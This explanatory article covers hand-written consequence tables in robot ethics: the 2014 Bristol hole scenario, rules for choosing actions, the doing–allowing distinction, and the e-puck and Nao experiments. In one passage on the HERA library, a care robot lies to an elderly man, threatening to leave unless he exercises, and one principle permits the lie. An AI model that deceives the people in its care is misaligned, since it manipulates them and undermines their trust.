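# Hand-specified consequence tables for robots that weigh harm to humans

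## What is a consequence table for a robot?

A consequence table for a robot lists the actions the robot could take next, with a number for each action's effect on the robot and on each person or group involved. A fixed rule then uses the numbers to choose an action. Such tables come from machine ethics, a small field in which engineers and philosophers try to build moral considerations into machines' decisions. Alan Winfield and Wenguo Liu of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory and Christian Blum of the Humboldt University in Berlin published the best-known example, a table with four rows, in 2014.

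Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an ethical robot*, imagine a robot and a person both heading for a hole large and deep enough to be a serious hazard to either. The robot can sense the hole and the person. Its four possible next moves are ahead and to the left, straight ahead, ahead and to the right, and standing still. For each move, the table gives one number for the robot and one for the person.

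| Robot's action | Robot | Human | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe; the human falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe; the human falls into the hole |

The numbers measure danger, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal. A 4 stands for a low-speed collision, which the three engineers describe as unsafe but probably low-risk. If the robot goes ahead left, it avoids the hole but doesn't change the person's course, so she falls in. Standing still has the same result for both and gets the same numbers. Going straight ahead is the worst move, because the robot and the person both fall into the hole. Only ahead right brings the human's number below 10. The robot crosses her path and they collide, which keeps her from reaching the hole.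 To do this, the robot gives up an option that is perfectly safe for itself.

Winfield and his co-authors offered these values as illustrations, introducing both the 10 and the 4 with the word "say". The later workshop slides *Towards an ethical robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2015) describe the top of the scale as "very dangerous" instead of fatal. In a talk, Winfield (2025) explained that the 4 stands for a collision, although the robots use simple obstacle avoidance and never touch. The values and the ratios between them are therefore only loosely calibrated to the harms they represent. The case for ahead right does not depend on close calibration, because it requires only that a bump is less bad for the person than the hole.

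Decision analysts use the term "consequence table" for a similar layout meant for human readers. IPBES's *Consequence Tables*, a guide from the intergovernmental biodiversity body, lists alternatives, expected consequences and trade-offs as the core of such a table. CHCF's *Consequence Tables and Strategy Tables* (2026) compares two routes from San Francisco to Los Angeles. Highway 5 takes 5 hours 51 minutes and costs $62, while Highway 101 takes 6 hours 34 minutes and costs $70. A person compares the times and costs and chooses. The robot's table lists parties instead of objectives and puts everything on one scale of danger. Nobody looks at it before the robot moves, so the weighing has to be in the software beforehand.

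### The four parts

Any system of this kind needs a list of candidate actions, a prediction of what each would lead to, a value for each predicted outcome, and a rule for selecting an action. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) specifies the parts separately in a version of the 2014 design rebuilt so that it could be checked mathematically. That version has a list of the actions open to the robot, a model that returns an outcome for each actor, a map from outcomes to whole numbers for ethical severity, and an order of precedence among the actors.

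This separation is useful because the model outputs only a description, such as ⟨human, hole⟩, and the map then assigns it a number. The eight cells of the 2014 table contain only three kinds of outcome (safe, collision, hole), so a designer who sets those to 0, 4 and 10 has specified every value in the table. The model's predictions determine which value goes in which cell.

A **candidate action** is one of the next actions the robot compares before it acts. For the thought experiment, the designers wrote four by hand to suit the situation. For their working robot, they laid a grid of 6 by 5 points over a square metre around the hole and the robot's goal, and treated a move to each point as a candidate. Computing time determined the number of candidates. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time and had half a second per cycle, so it could simulate 300 seconds, enough for about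 30 actions with 10 seconds of look-ahead each.

Later systems generate the list of actions differently. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, report that a second Bristol version, on humanoid robots, compared a small set of options supplied by the robot's underlying controller. They point out that this controller must have been using ethical considerations implicitly, since it decided which options the ethical layer compared. In the system described in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024), a planning module proposes points at which the robot could intercept a person who is walking towards danger. The way the list is generated matters because the robot cannot choose an action that is missing from it, whatever values the table contains. Coverage is the share of situations the robot can meet for which the table has the right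 actions, outcomes and parties.

**Prediction** is the part the robot does most for itself. A consequence engine is the part of its software that simulates each candidate action and outputs the predicted outcomes. According to *Experiments in artificial culture*, the engine's simulator contains a model of the robot, an exact copy of the robot's controller, and a model of the world, which the software sets to match the robot's current surroundings. The engine simulates the actions one after another, then starts again half a second later with updated positions.

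The robot also has to predict what the person will do. The 2014 robot did this crudely, by assuming she would continue in a straight line at her current speed. Prediction doesn't require a physics simulator. Dennis and colleagues used a board of 5 by 5 squares with a hole in the middle, and their program traced the squares the robot would cross on its way to a new position. It predicted that the robot would fall in if its path crossed the hole, that the robot and a person would collide if the path crossed her square, and that a person standing next to the hole would fall.

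Even the 2014 world model was pre-programmed, and Winfield writes on his blog that the experimenters simply told the robot where the hole was. The software could work out who was about to reach the hole, but the designers had supplied the knowledge that people should be kept out of it.

An **outcome value** is the number in one cell of the table. The designer has to choose it, for example by deciding that a bump is a 4, because no sensor or simulation supplies it. With 30 candidates, Winfield and his co-authors used a formula instead of filling in cells by hand, but the formula still depends on the designer's judgement. The value also combines how bad an outcome is with how likely it is, which other methods keep separate. For example, the 2014 paper gives its top rating to "likely to fall into a hole".

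Anyone can read hand-written values, but a mistake in them directly affects the robot's behaviour. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, argues that even a small typing error could reverse the robot's priorities in the humanoid version. The four-row table supports his view, because if someone types 40 instead of 4 in the human column, the other three actions tie as the best for the human, and the robot lets her fall.

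**Selection rule.** The selection rule is the fixed procedure that the robot applies to the outcome values to choose an action. The designer writes this too. Under the 2014 rule, the robot protects itself if all its actions leave the human equally safe. Otherwise, it takes the action that is least unsafe for the human. There are two main kinds of rule. A precedence rule keeps the actions that are best for the party with the highest priority, then chooses among those based on the outcomes for the next party. A weighted sum multiplies each party's value by a weight, adds the results and picks the action with the best total.

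Winfield and his co-authors kept the consequence engine outside the robot's main control loop. It runs in parallel and moderates the controller's ordinary choices. Without it, the robot still drives around normally but cannot predict what would happen if it took a given action.

### Why avoiding collisions is not enough

Mobile robots already avoid obstacles, usually by turning or stopping when a proximity sensor detects something close, but this alone does not protect people from other hazards. In the 2014 scenario, two robots that count as safe by the usual standard would let a person fall into a hole. One attends only to its own column of the table, so it goes ahead left or stands still. The other has a strict rule against touching people, so it also stays out of her way.

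Dennis and Fisher describe the difference as one between direct and indirect harm. Colliding with someone is a direct harm, and obstacle avoidance deals with it. Failing to intercept someone who is walking into danger is an indirect harm. A proximity sensor can't show where that person will be in ten seconds, so to detect this kind of harm, the robot must predict what will happen to them under each of its options, including doing nothing.

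Prediction also helps with ordinary safety. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) describes a test in which one robot with a consequence engine had to get down a corridor past five others that moved about with simple obstacle avoidance. The five were proxy humans, robots that stand in for people in an experiment. The robot with the consequence engine travelled a relatively small extra distance, and the likelihood that any of the five came within its safety radius fell to zero. That experiment needed forecasts but no trade-off between parties. The human column becomes necessary when the robot's safest move differs from the person's.

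A robot with the 2014 rule may deliberately get in someone's way because of a forecast that turns out to be wrong. The person may have seen the hole and be about to stop. By default, the Bristol robots treated every proxy human as unaware of the danger. In some later experiments, Winfield's group had the robot call out a warning. If the other robot replied that it had understood, the first robot reclassified it as responsible and did not intervene. This is harder with real people, since many of them will not answer. Whether the bump is worth risking depends on how accurate the predictions are, and in the scenario they are assumed to be perfect.

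In every run of the simplest laboratory version, the robot with the engine diverted a single proxy human from a virtual hole.

### Where the idea came from

The stated inspiration is Isaac Asimov, whose science-fiction stories gave robots three laws. The first forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Winfield and his co-authors named their robot A after him and wrote that their rule fits the first law remarkably well, because the robot avoids colliding with people but may collide with one to prevent something worse. Winfield's blog adds the third law, under which a robot protects itself where the other laws permit. The four-row table does not include the second law, obedience to human orders. Winfield and his co-authors also noted that nobody has seriously proposed building real robots to Asimov's specification.

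James Gips, a computer scientist, described the method in general terms before the 2014 table was made. In *Towards the Ethical Robot*, he wrote that a robot that reasons from consequences would have to list possible actions, evaluate each by the sum of good or bad it causes to persons, and select the best. He also asked whose well-being goes into the sum, and whether strangers, whales or robots count. In a consequence table, the answer determines which columns to include. The 2014 table has one column for the robot and one for the human, and it records only danger, so it has no cell for a benefit to anyone.

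The demand that machines take account of harm came from Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*. They compared an autonomous system that causes harm in ignorance with a toaster that catches fire. Neither is to blame, but they thought this gave too little protection to the people who might get hurt, so a system meant to minimise harm must be "cognizant of possible harmful consequences" and select its actions accordingly. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen made the same demand in their book *Moral Machines*. Winfield and his co-authors quote it on the first page of the 2014 paper, and the table is a fairly literal answer to it.

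On the engineering side, there was the ethical governor, a module that checks a robot's proposed actions and blocks forbidden ones. *Machine Ethics*, by Winfield, Michael and colleagues, credits the roboticist Ronald Arkin with the earliest practical proposal, which he designed for autonomous weapons and did not test on real robots. Winfield started from a similar design. In a talk summarised in Robohub's *ethical robots some technical and ethical challenges*, he first described a safety architecture that inhibits unsafe actions and lets the robot's usual controller choose among the rest. He then argued that it was "surprisingly easy" to extend the design so that the robot predicts which of its actions would minimise harm to a human.

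Convenience played a part in the choice of moral theory. In Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield observes that a simulation can estimate consequences, whereas it is much harder to see how to build a robot that acts on duties or virtues. This is a good reason for an engineer to begin with consequences, but it doesn't show that consequences are all that matters morally, and the 2014 paper does not claim that they are. The paper describes its robot as "minimally ethical" and does not suggest that it is ethical in any formal sense that an ethicist might accept.

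Some critics think even that is too much and call such machines "safety plus", meaning that they extend the range of safe behaviour but do nothing ethical. Winfield, Michael and colleagues reply with the example of a child who is engrossed in her phone and about to walk into a hole in the pavement. A passer-by who stops her keeps her safe, and bystanders would also call it the act of a good person because of the intention behind it. Winfield and colleagues concede that robots have no intentions and locate the good intention in the designers. This is a sensible answer, but it concedes much of the critics' point, since whatever is ethical about the robot's swerve to the right then lies with the people who wrote the 4 and the 10. A moral philosopher they consulted granted that the robot is "capable of attending to one kind of moral consideration", which is a weaker claim than that it can choose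 the right action all things considered.

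## How does the robot choose an action from the table?

The robot's action depends on both the outcome values and the rule it uses to choose among the four rows. In the hole scenario, the robot moves into the person's path under some plausible rules and stays out of her way under others, even though the values are the same.

### The 2014 if-then rule

Winfield and colleagues' if-then rule uses the robot's own safety only if all of the robot's actions are equally safe for the human. Her danger values are 10 for ahead left, 10 for ahead, 4 for ahead right and 10 for standing still. Because these values differ, the software outputs ahead right, the least unsafe action for her.

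The robot's own column doesn't affect this result. The robot would still go ahead right if the collision were scored 9 for it instead of 4.

Actions also count as "equally safe" when the robot can't save the person whatever it does. Suppose she is so close to the hole that the robot can't reach her in time. In that case, ahead right gets a 10 in the human column like the other actions, so the condition holds and the software outputs ahead left and standing still. The robot protects itself, just as it would if she were in no danger. That is sensible for a machine that can only move around, since wrecking itself would not help her. A robot that could shout or call an ambulance ought to do so, but the designer would have to add that action to the table and give it a lower human value.

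The rule developed from an earlier one for a robot on its own. In *Robots with Internal Models*, Winfield (2014) describes a robot with a wall to its left and a hole straight ahead, and labels each action as either a collision or no collision. Moving ahead right and standing still are free of collisions, so the software passes both to the robot's controller, which would choose ahead right because it leads towards the destination. If every action is unsafe, however, the controller receives no options. Winfield therefore proposed estimating how risky each action is, so that the robot could still take the least unsafe one. The scale from 0 to 10 provides such an estimate.

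The 2014 rule also outputs a set of actions and leaves the final choice to the controller. If a fifth action gave the person a 4 but destroyed the robot, the rule would output both that action and ahead right. The rule compares only the human values, so it would not favour the collision that the robot survives.

### Filtering by precedence

The precedence rule that Dennis and colleagues wrote for their 2015 version does not have this gap. Let S(a, p) be the total severity of action a for party p, which is the sum of the outcome values that the action brings to that party. For a set of actions A, the rule's filter is:

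keep(p, A) = all actions a in A such that S(a, p) ≤ S(b, p) for every other action b in A

The software applies the filter for the first party on the list, then applies it to the remaining actions for each later party in turn. It then uses a separate measure to pick one of the actions that are left. In the 2015 version, this measure was the distance to the robot's goal.

With the same table, the robot's action can depend on whether the filter considers the human or the robot first. If the human comes first, the filter compares the human's values of 10, 10, 4 and 10 and keeps only ahead right, so the robot's values have no effect. If the robot comes first, the filter compares the robot's values of 0, 10, 4 and 0 and keeps ahead left and standing still. Both have a 10 for the human, so both remain, and the person falls into the hole either way.

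If the person is doomed, all four actions pass the human's step, and the robot's step keeps the two that are safe for the robot. This matches the 2014 rule. The imaginary fifth action and ahead right both pass the human's step, but the robot's step then removes the fifth action because it destroys the robot.

The parties on the list are types, such as "human" and "robot", so the sum in S(a, p) adds up the harm to everyone of that type. Dennis and colleagues wanted the robot to minimise the number of people harmed. With the 2014 values, three collisions add up to 12 and one fall into the hole counts as 10, so a robot that had to choose between bumping three people and letting a fourth fall would let the fourth fall. The exact sizes of the numbers matter here because the filter weighs one person's danger against another's, although it never weighs a person's danger against the robot's. Treating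 each person as a separate type would avoid the addition but would require ranking people in advance.

The strict order between types also has a drawback. Suppose one action gives the person a 3 and destroys the robot, while another gives her a 4 and leaves the robot unharmed. The filter keeps the action that destroys the robot because it is one point better for the person. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their language cannot express exceptions to the order, and suggest that it might be acceptable for a robot to move "too close" to a human if that saved it from destruction. A wrecked robot is expensive and can't help the next person, so the objection holds even if robots have no interests of their own. Their language also gives an outcome the same severity in every context, which they expected to be too simple for homes, where privacy may compete with a need to report something.

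### Adding the columns together

A weighted sum instead trades off danger to the robot against danger to the human. Each action's total is the robot's value plus w times the human's value, where w is the weight on the human's danger. The robot picks the action with the lowest total. The total is 4 + 4w for ahead right and 10w for both standing still and ahead left. Ahead has a total of 10 + 10w, which is always the highest.

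The robot therefore intervenes if 4 + 4w is less than 10w, which means that w must be greater than 2/3.

| Weight on the human (w) | Cost of ahead right | Cost of standing still | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 6 | 5 | The robot keeps away |
| 2/3 | 6.67 | 6.67 | Tie |
| 1 | 8 | 10 | The robot intervenes |
| 10 | 44 | 100 | The robot intervenes |

The robot will intervene if it gives the person's danger the same weight as its own, but it will let her fall if it gives her danger half that weight. If the collision is rated r for the robot and h for the human, the robot intervenes when w, the weight on the human's danger, is greater than r / (10 − h). If the collision would destroy the robot, r is 10 and the threshold rises from 0.67 to 1.67. The result therefore depends on the ratios between the values, whereas the filter depends only on their order when it compares one robot with one person.

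A weighted sum behaves like a precedence rule if the weight w on the human's value is large enough. On a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 10, the robot's values for two actions differ by at most 10, and the human's values, if they differ, differ by at least 1. With any w above 10, the smallest improvement for the human therefore outweighs the largest loss for the robot. A designer who finds this excessive could choose a weight of 5. The robot would then still collide with the person to keep her out of the hole, but would not destroy itself to reduce her danger from 4 to 3.

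According to Dennis and Fisher, both Bristol versions combined their scores in a weighted sum, and only the rebuilt version of 2015 compared severity and victims step by step. In the original robot, an action's score depended on how close it brought the robot to its goal, whether the robot or a proxy human was in danger, and how close the robot would get to the proxy humans. The scale was reversed, so the robot chose the action with the highest score. Dennis and colleagues report that the 2014 team set the weights so that danger to a human ruled out an action, as it would under a precedence rule.

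If the sum includes the goal, badly chosen weights could let progress on an errand make up for some danger to a person, a risk that the four-row table does not show. The 2015 version rules this out because it uses distance to the goal only after the filter has finished. Dennis and Fisher object more broadly to methods that maximise a single quantity, arguing that human well-being is not easy to capture in a function. They also warn that optimising over several objectives makes a robot's decisions harder to understand and verify. The threshold of 2/3 is easy to find with two columns and one weight, but it would be much harder to find with four scores and 30 candidate actions.

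Some rules need neither a weight nor an order of priority. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) lists the moral principles that researchers have turned into formal logic, including one that rejects an action if its worst consequence is the worst among all the alternatives. This principle, applied to both columns together, rejects the three actions that contain a 10 and leaves ahead right. But if the collision would destroy the robot, every row contains a 10 and the principle can't distinguish between the actions.

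### Why the table cannot apply a ban on causing injury

Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm. These two requirements conflict at the hole, because the robot can prevent the fall only by risking a collision. Under the 2014 rule, the robot takes that risk. Another designer might want a robot that never injures anyone, even to prevent greater harm.

The table lacks the information that this rule needs. Its human column contains a 4 for a collision that the robot causes and a 10 for a fall that the robot fails to prevent. A reader can tell the two kinds of harm apart from the description beside each row, but the selection rule uses only the numbers, which don't record the difference. A ban on every action with a human value above 0 would exclude all four rows. If the designer entered 11 for the collision, the precedence filter would keep the robot out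 of the person's way, but the number would no longer measure the danger to her.

Philosophers call this the distinction between doing and allowing harm. Someone who pushes a swimmer's head under water does harm, while someone who watches a swimmer drown allows it, though both could have prevented the harm, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains. Deontologists hold that results alone do not settle whether an act is right. Most of them also accept that, other things being equal, doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing it, as the philosophy article *Letting Climate Change* puts it.

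James Rachels attacked the doctrine in 1975 with two stories. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thought Jones no better than Smith and concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. A designer who compares only the numbers in the human column in effect agrees with Rachels. Warren Quinn replied that the doctrine concerns justification. Two unjustified acts can be equally bad even if killing normally requires a much stronger reason than letting someone die.

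Quinn's version of the doctrine does not obviously forbid the robot's swerve to the right. There is a strong reason for the collision, because the bump causes a small harm but keeps that same person out of the hole, which would harm them far more. An absolute ban on causing injury is stricter than the doctrine and harder to defend here.

Adding a fixed penalty to every harm that the robot causes might give good results at the hole but bad ones elsewhere. With a penalty of 3 points, for example, the collision would count as 7 for the human, and the robot would still intervene under the 2014 rule. But using a fixed penalty assumes that moral factors add. In his reply to Rachels, Shelly Kagan doubted that the moral status of an act is always a sum in which each factor contributes separately, and asked why the factors should add rather than, for example, multiply.

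The robot would also need a test for what it has caused. It could ask whether the harm would have happened if it had not been there. Without the robot, the person would still fall, but nobody would bump into her, so the test sorts the rows correctly. Frances Howard-Snyder's counterexample is a torturer whose colleague would have done the same work at the same time if he had stayed at home. The victim would have died anyway, yet the torturer clearly killed him. Likewise, a robot that knocks someone over would not count as causing the injury if a second robot was about to do it.

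*Counterfactual harm* (2022) measures harm against what would have happened under a default action. In the four-row table, standing still could be the default, since the engine has already simulated it. The person's value is 10 if the robot stands still and 4 in a collision, so the collision leaves her better off and does not count as harm overall. If the default were to rescue people, standing still would be the harmful choice. Banning harm in this sense therefore requires deciding what robots ordinarily owe to people, which the table doesn't specify.

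### Adding causes to the values

The HERA (hybrid ethical reasoning agents) software library records causes alongside hand-set values. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes a model that lists the available actions and their possible consequences, with a whole-number utility for each, where higher is better. The model also contains an equation for every consequence that gives the conditions under which it occurs, and a list of what the agent intends by each action. An action counts as the cause of a consequence if both occur and the consequence would not have occurred without the action.

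HERA then tests each action against a moral principle written as a logical formula. The utilitarian principle permits only the actions with the highest total utility. The Pareto principle forbids an action if an alternative is better in some respect and worse in none. The do-no-harm principle forbids an action that causes anything bad. The principle of double effect permits a bad side effect if the good outweighs it, but forbids using something bad as a means to a good end.

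The same utilities can lead to different choices under different ethical principles. In one example, a care robot tells the elderly Mr Smith that it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. This is a lie, but he exercises and becomes healthy. His false belief has a utility of −1 and his health has +5. The utilitarian principle permits the lie and forbids refraining from it. The Pareto principle permits both options, because each is better in one respect. The principle of double effect forbids the lie, because the false belief is the means to his health.

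The hole scenario fits into a model of this kind. A simple version has only two actions, going ahead right and standing still, and leaves out the danger to the robot. The bump has a utility of −4 and the fall −10. Avoiding them has utilities of +4 and +10, because in HERA's examples a harm that does not occur also has positive utility. Going ahead right then totals 6, and standing still totals −6.

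| Principle | Ahead right | Stand still |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Permits | Forbids |
| Pareto | Permits | Permits |
| Do no harm | Forbids | Permits |
| Double effect, with the bump as a side effect | Permits | Does not apply |
| Double effect, with the bump as the means | Forbids | Does not apply |

The last two rows differ only in one equation. The bump is a side effect of the rescue if the designer writes that the person falls unless the robot goes ahead right, but if the designer writes that she falls unless the robot bumps into her, the bump is the means of rescue and double effect forbids it. The second equation is closer to the 2014 story, in which the collision keeps her from reaching the hole. In the laboratory, the proxy human turned away without contact, so the bump was unnecessary there. The designer can therefore reverse the verdict by describing the mechanism differently,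 without changing the values or the principle.

Standing still passes the do-no-harm test because of another modelling decision. Lindner and Möllney explain in *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles* that the action of refraining never appears in HERA's equations, so it never causes anything. In their example, a runaway trolley will kill one person unless a bystander pulls a lever, which would make it kill a different person instead. The do-no-harm principle forbids pulling the lever and permits leaving it alone. This matches the ordinary idea of letting something happen, but it depends on how causation is defined. On a common account described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who fails to water the houseplants causes their death. A robot that had left a hatch open a minute earlier could also stand still and pass the test, unless the designer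 included the earlier action in the model.

HERA's test for causes also produces some odd results. In another of the 2017 examples, a boat will sink and drown everyone unless the crew throws the heaviest passenger overboard. He would die in either case, so throwing him into the sea does not count as the cause of his death, and double effect permits it. By this reasoning, a robot that pushes a person into the hole has not caused her fall if she would have fallen in anyway.

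Lindner and colleagues note that their models do not represent the affected people explicitly, so a principle cannot take into account that someone who is harmed also receives a benefit that makes up for it. This limitation matters even more in the hole example, where the do-no-harm principle forbids the bump even though the bump saves the person it hurts. The 2014 table has a column for her but does not record who caused each outcome. A rule that allowed a robot to hurt someone slightly to protect her, but never to protect a stranger, would need both kinds of information.

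People also have to write the causal models in advance. Nallur praises HERA's flexibility but objects that the robot cannot change its causal graphs in response to new information or a new environment. Lindner and colleagues accept that this engineering is a limitation, but see an advantage in having several principles available. If the principles disagree, the robot can signal that it is uncertain and ask people what they think is right. That could work for a care robot deciding whether to lie, but it is less useful for a robot that has a few seconds before someone reaches a hole.

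The 2015 engine evaluated one action at a time, so it could not detect when a harmless move would leave the robot with only harmful ones. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) extended the principles to whole plans. A plan passes the do-no-harm test, as defined in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022), if it has caused none of the bad facts that hold when it ends.

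A principle may permit several actions or none, so knowing which actions are permissible may not settle which one the robot should take. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) proposes separating the two steps. One module uses explicit moral reasoning to identify the permitted types of action, and another picks whatever best serves the robot's task within those limits. The 2014 robot's software was similarly divided between the engine and the controller. With this design, a person's safety can depend on the robot's task if the first module is lenient. For example, the Pareto principle would permit both ahead right and standing still at the hole, so whether the robot saved her would depend on which action better suited its errand.

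## What happened when robots were built to work this way?

The Bristol group built consequence engines into the e-puck, a small wheeled robot designed for teaching engineering, and the Nao, a walking humanoid. Both reliably kept a single proxy human out of danger, but they behaved in ways their designers had not expected when two were in danger at once.

### The e-puck trials

Winfield and colleagues used a 220 by 180 cm arena with a virtual hole, a 60 cm square that existed only in the software. Robot A had the consequence engine. Robot H, the proxy human, could avoid obstacles with its infra-red sensors but had no information about the hole, so it drove in unless something got in its way.

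Every half second, the engine predicted what would happen over the next 10 seconds, in which H could travel 0.7 m and A up to 1 m. The engine could therefore detect danger to H only once H was within about 0.7 m of the hole.

The formula for the values of the 30 or so candidate actions used potential functions, which give every position in the arena a score. One function depended on the distance to A's goal and drew A towards it. A second, stronger function applied only if the simulation showed that another robot was in danger, and it favoured positions closer to that robot. The software added the functions together to get the basic value of moving to each grid point. It then took into account the predicted danger to every robot, which gave it the equivalent of the table's human column. Winfield and colleagues report that the second function wasn't strictly necessary but made A react much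 faster.

Unlike the four-row table, which gives a collision a score of 4, these values include no penalty for coming close to another robot in normal operation. According to the 2014 paper, the engineers left it out because the e-pucks' ordinary collision avoidance already dealt with that, though later accounts from the same group do list closeness among the robot's scores. On the 2014 account, the trials therefore tested whether a robot could intercept someone in time, but not whether it would accept a collision to prevent a fall.

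In the first trial, A was alone. The engineers placed its goal so that the first potential function would have driven it straight into the hole. The engine penalised the actions that ended there, and A went round the hole every time.

In the second trial, H started out pointing at the hole. In a typical run, the engine detected the danger after about 4 seconds, and A was in H's path by 5.6 seconds. H's collision avoidance turned it away from the hole, and A reached its own goal after 14.8 seconds. A rescued H in every run, but the paper gives the sample size only as "a number of experiments".

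A's forecasts were imperfect because H did not travel in the straight line that the engine assumed, and the simulator did not match the real robots exactly. The errors did not build up, because the engine discarded its forecast every half second and started again from H's measured position. The error also shrank as A came closer to H. But these restarts caused trouble in the third trial.

### Two proxy humans and no tie-break

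For the third trial, Winfield and colleagues added another proxy human, H2. H and H2 started at equal distances from the hole, both pointed towards it. Winfield gave the results of all 33 runs in *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (Robohub, 2014).

| Proxy humans rescued | Runs | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14 | 42% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Both | 3 | 9% |

A rescued at least one of them in 19 runs, or about 58%. The engine would have had no basis for choosing between H and H2 if their positions had matched exactly, but the robots never started in precisely the same places or at the same moment. Because the engine ran only twice a second, it sometimes detected the danger to one robot a cycle before the danger to the other. A then set off towards the first and rescued it by chance. This left the same situation as in the second trial, and A rescued the other robot too if there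 was enough time left.

In the 14 failures, A had enough time to rescue one of the two robots. The videos showed it setting off towards one, turning towards the other almost immediately, and losing too much time to reach either. Winfield called this dithering. The engine kept no record of what it had chosen half a second earlier, so a slight change in the robots' positions could reverse the choice. In one of these runs, A had detected both dangers by the 5.7-second mark and had missed its chance by the 10.5-second mark.

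The engineers deliberately left out a rule for choosing between H and H2. They thought such a rule should have an ethical basis and that ethicists should decide it. They also wanted to see how the robot would handle an evenly balanced dilemma. Their first reason makes sense if the rule would rank people, for example by age. But A's main problem was that it did not keep to a choice. A rule that picked one person at random and kept to that choice until the rescue was complete would have treated them equally. Since there was time to reach one of them, it should have saved at least one in nearly every run. Without such a rule, A lost both in 14 of 33 runs.

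### The Nao experiments

In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) started from an ordinary robot controller with three layers. The top layer sets goals, such as delivering a package to a room. The middle layer divides a goal into tasks, such as opening a door, and the bottom layer turns the tasks into movements. They added a fourth layer, called the ethical layer, to check behaviour before the robot carries it out. Like the e-puck's consequence engine, this layer simulates each candidate action. It reduces each predicted outcome to one number and uses these numbers to determine which action the controller carries out.

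One Nao had the ethical layer and another acted as the proxy human. The arena measured 3 by 2.5 m and contained two small tables, A and B, as possible destinations. The experimenters could designate either one as dangerous. The proxy could say aloud which table the other robot should go to, and that robot used speech recognition to identify the order.

The software worked out where the proxy was going by comparing the direction of its gaze with the directions of the two tables. The robot could walk to either table or to one of three points along the proxy's predicted path, but the software dropped any point that the robot could not reach before the proxy. If the proxy was standing still, only the two tables remained. The Nao compared at most five actions, far fewer than the e-puck's 30. Vanderelst and Winfield defended the short list because it lets a robot respond quickly and because research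 suggests that people compare only two or three strategies at a time.

They designed four tests around the order of priority in Asimov's laws, which is human safety, then obedience, then the robot's own safety.

| Test | Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | The robot's initial goal is dangerous; the proxy stands still and gives no order | It went to the safe table instead |
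| Obedience | As above, but the proxy orders the robot to the dangerous table | It went to the dangerous table |
| Human safety | The proxy walks towards the dangerous table | It intercepted the proxy, then went to its own goal |
| Human safety and obedience | As above, but the proxy has ordered the robot to the other table | It intercepted the proxy, then carried out the order |

Vanderelst and Winfield ran five trials of each test. They used the same code throughout and changed only the destinations and the location of the danger, so the robot's success did not depend on someone adjusting its software to each situation. Their earlier preprint, *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016), also reports a check on the last test. When the proxy was walking towards a safe table, the robot did not intercept it and went straight to the dangerous table as ordered. This shows that the robot put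 off an order only if the proxy was in danger.

The human safety test comes closest to the trade-off in the 2014 consequence table. The robot had to walk towards the danger to block the proxy's path, and it ended up nearer to the dangerous table than the proxy did.

### How the Nao's software scored safety

The Nao's scale runs the other way from the 2014 table, so a higher value is safer. For the proxy human, the value depends only on d, the predicted final distance in metres from the dangerous place:

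safety = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(d − 0.25)))

At the dangerous place, d is 0 and the exponent is 2.5. Since exp(2.5) is about 12.2, the safety value is 1/13.2, or about 0.08. At 0.25 m the exponent is 0, so the value is 0.5. At 0.5 m the exponent is −2.5 and the value is about 0.92. Beyond that, the curve is almost flat, so someone 2 m from the danger scores hardly more than someone 1 m away.

The software treats the proxy as out of danger if its value is above 0.75. For the formula to give 0.75, the exponential must equal 1/3, so 10(d − 0.25) must equal ln 3, or about 1.10. The distance d is therefore 0.25 + 0.11, or about 0.36 m.

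If an action leaves the proxy's safety value at or below 0.75, that value becomes the action's overall value. Above 0.75, the overall value depends on the robot's own safety, calculated with the same formula, and on whether the action obeys an order. The software scores obedience as 1, disobedience as −1, and the absence of an order as 0. Disobeying an order lowers the overall value by more than staying safe can raise it, so the robot walks to the dangerous table when told to. The ethical layer imposes the best action only if its value is at least 0.2 higher than that of the next best, so that small measurement errors do not make the robot switch back and forth.

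Near the threshold, this formula can make the robot put its own safety ahead of a person's, although Vanderelst and Winfield write that it makes the robot consider its own safety only if doing so doesn't result in harm or disobedience. Suppose there is no order and the robot has two options. The first leaves a person 0.35 m from the danger, where her safety value is 0.73. This is below the threshold, so the action's overall value is also 0.73. The second leaves her 0.5 m away, with a safety value of 0.92, but puts the robot in the dangerous place. She now counts as safe, so the overall value depends on the robot's own safety and cannot be higher than 0.08. The robot would choose the first option and leave her in what its software classifies as danger.

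The 2016 preprint had a simpler rule without this flaw. If there was no order and the proxy was safe, the software added the robot's safety value to the proxy's. In all other cases it used only the proxy's. With one person, an action that made her safe therefore always had a higher value than one that did not. However, the rule assigned no value to obedience. An order only removed the robot's own safety from the calculation. All the actions then had the same value, so the ethical layer had no basis for interrupting the robot as it walked to the dangerous table.

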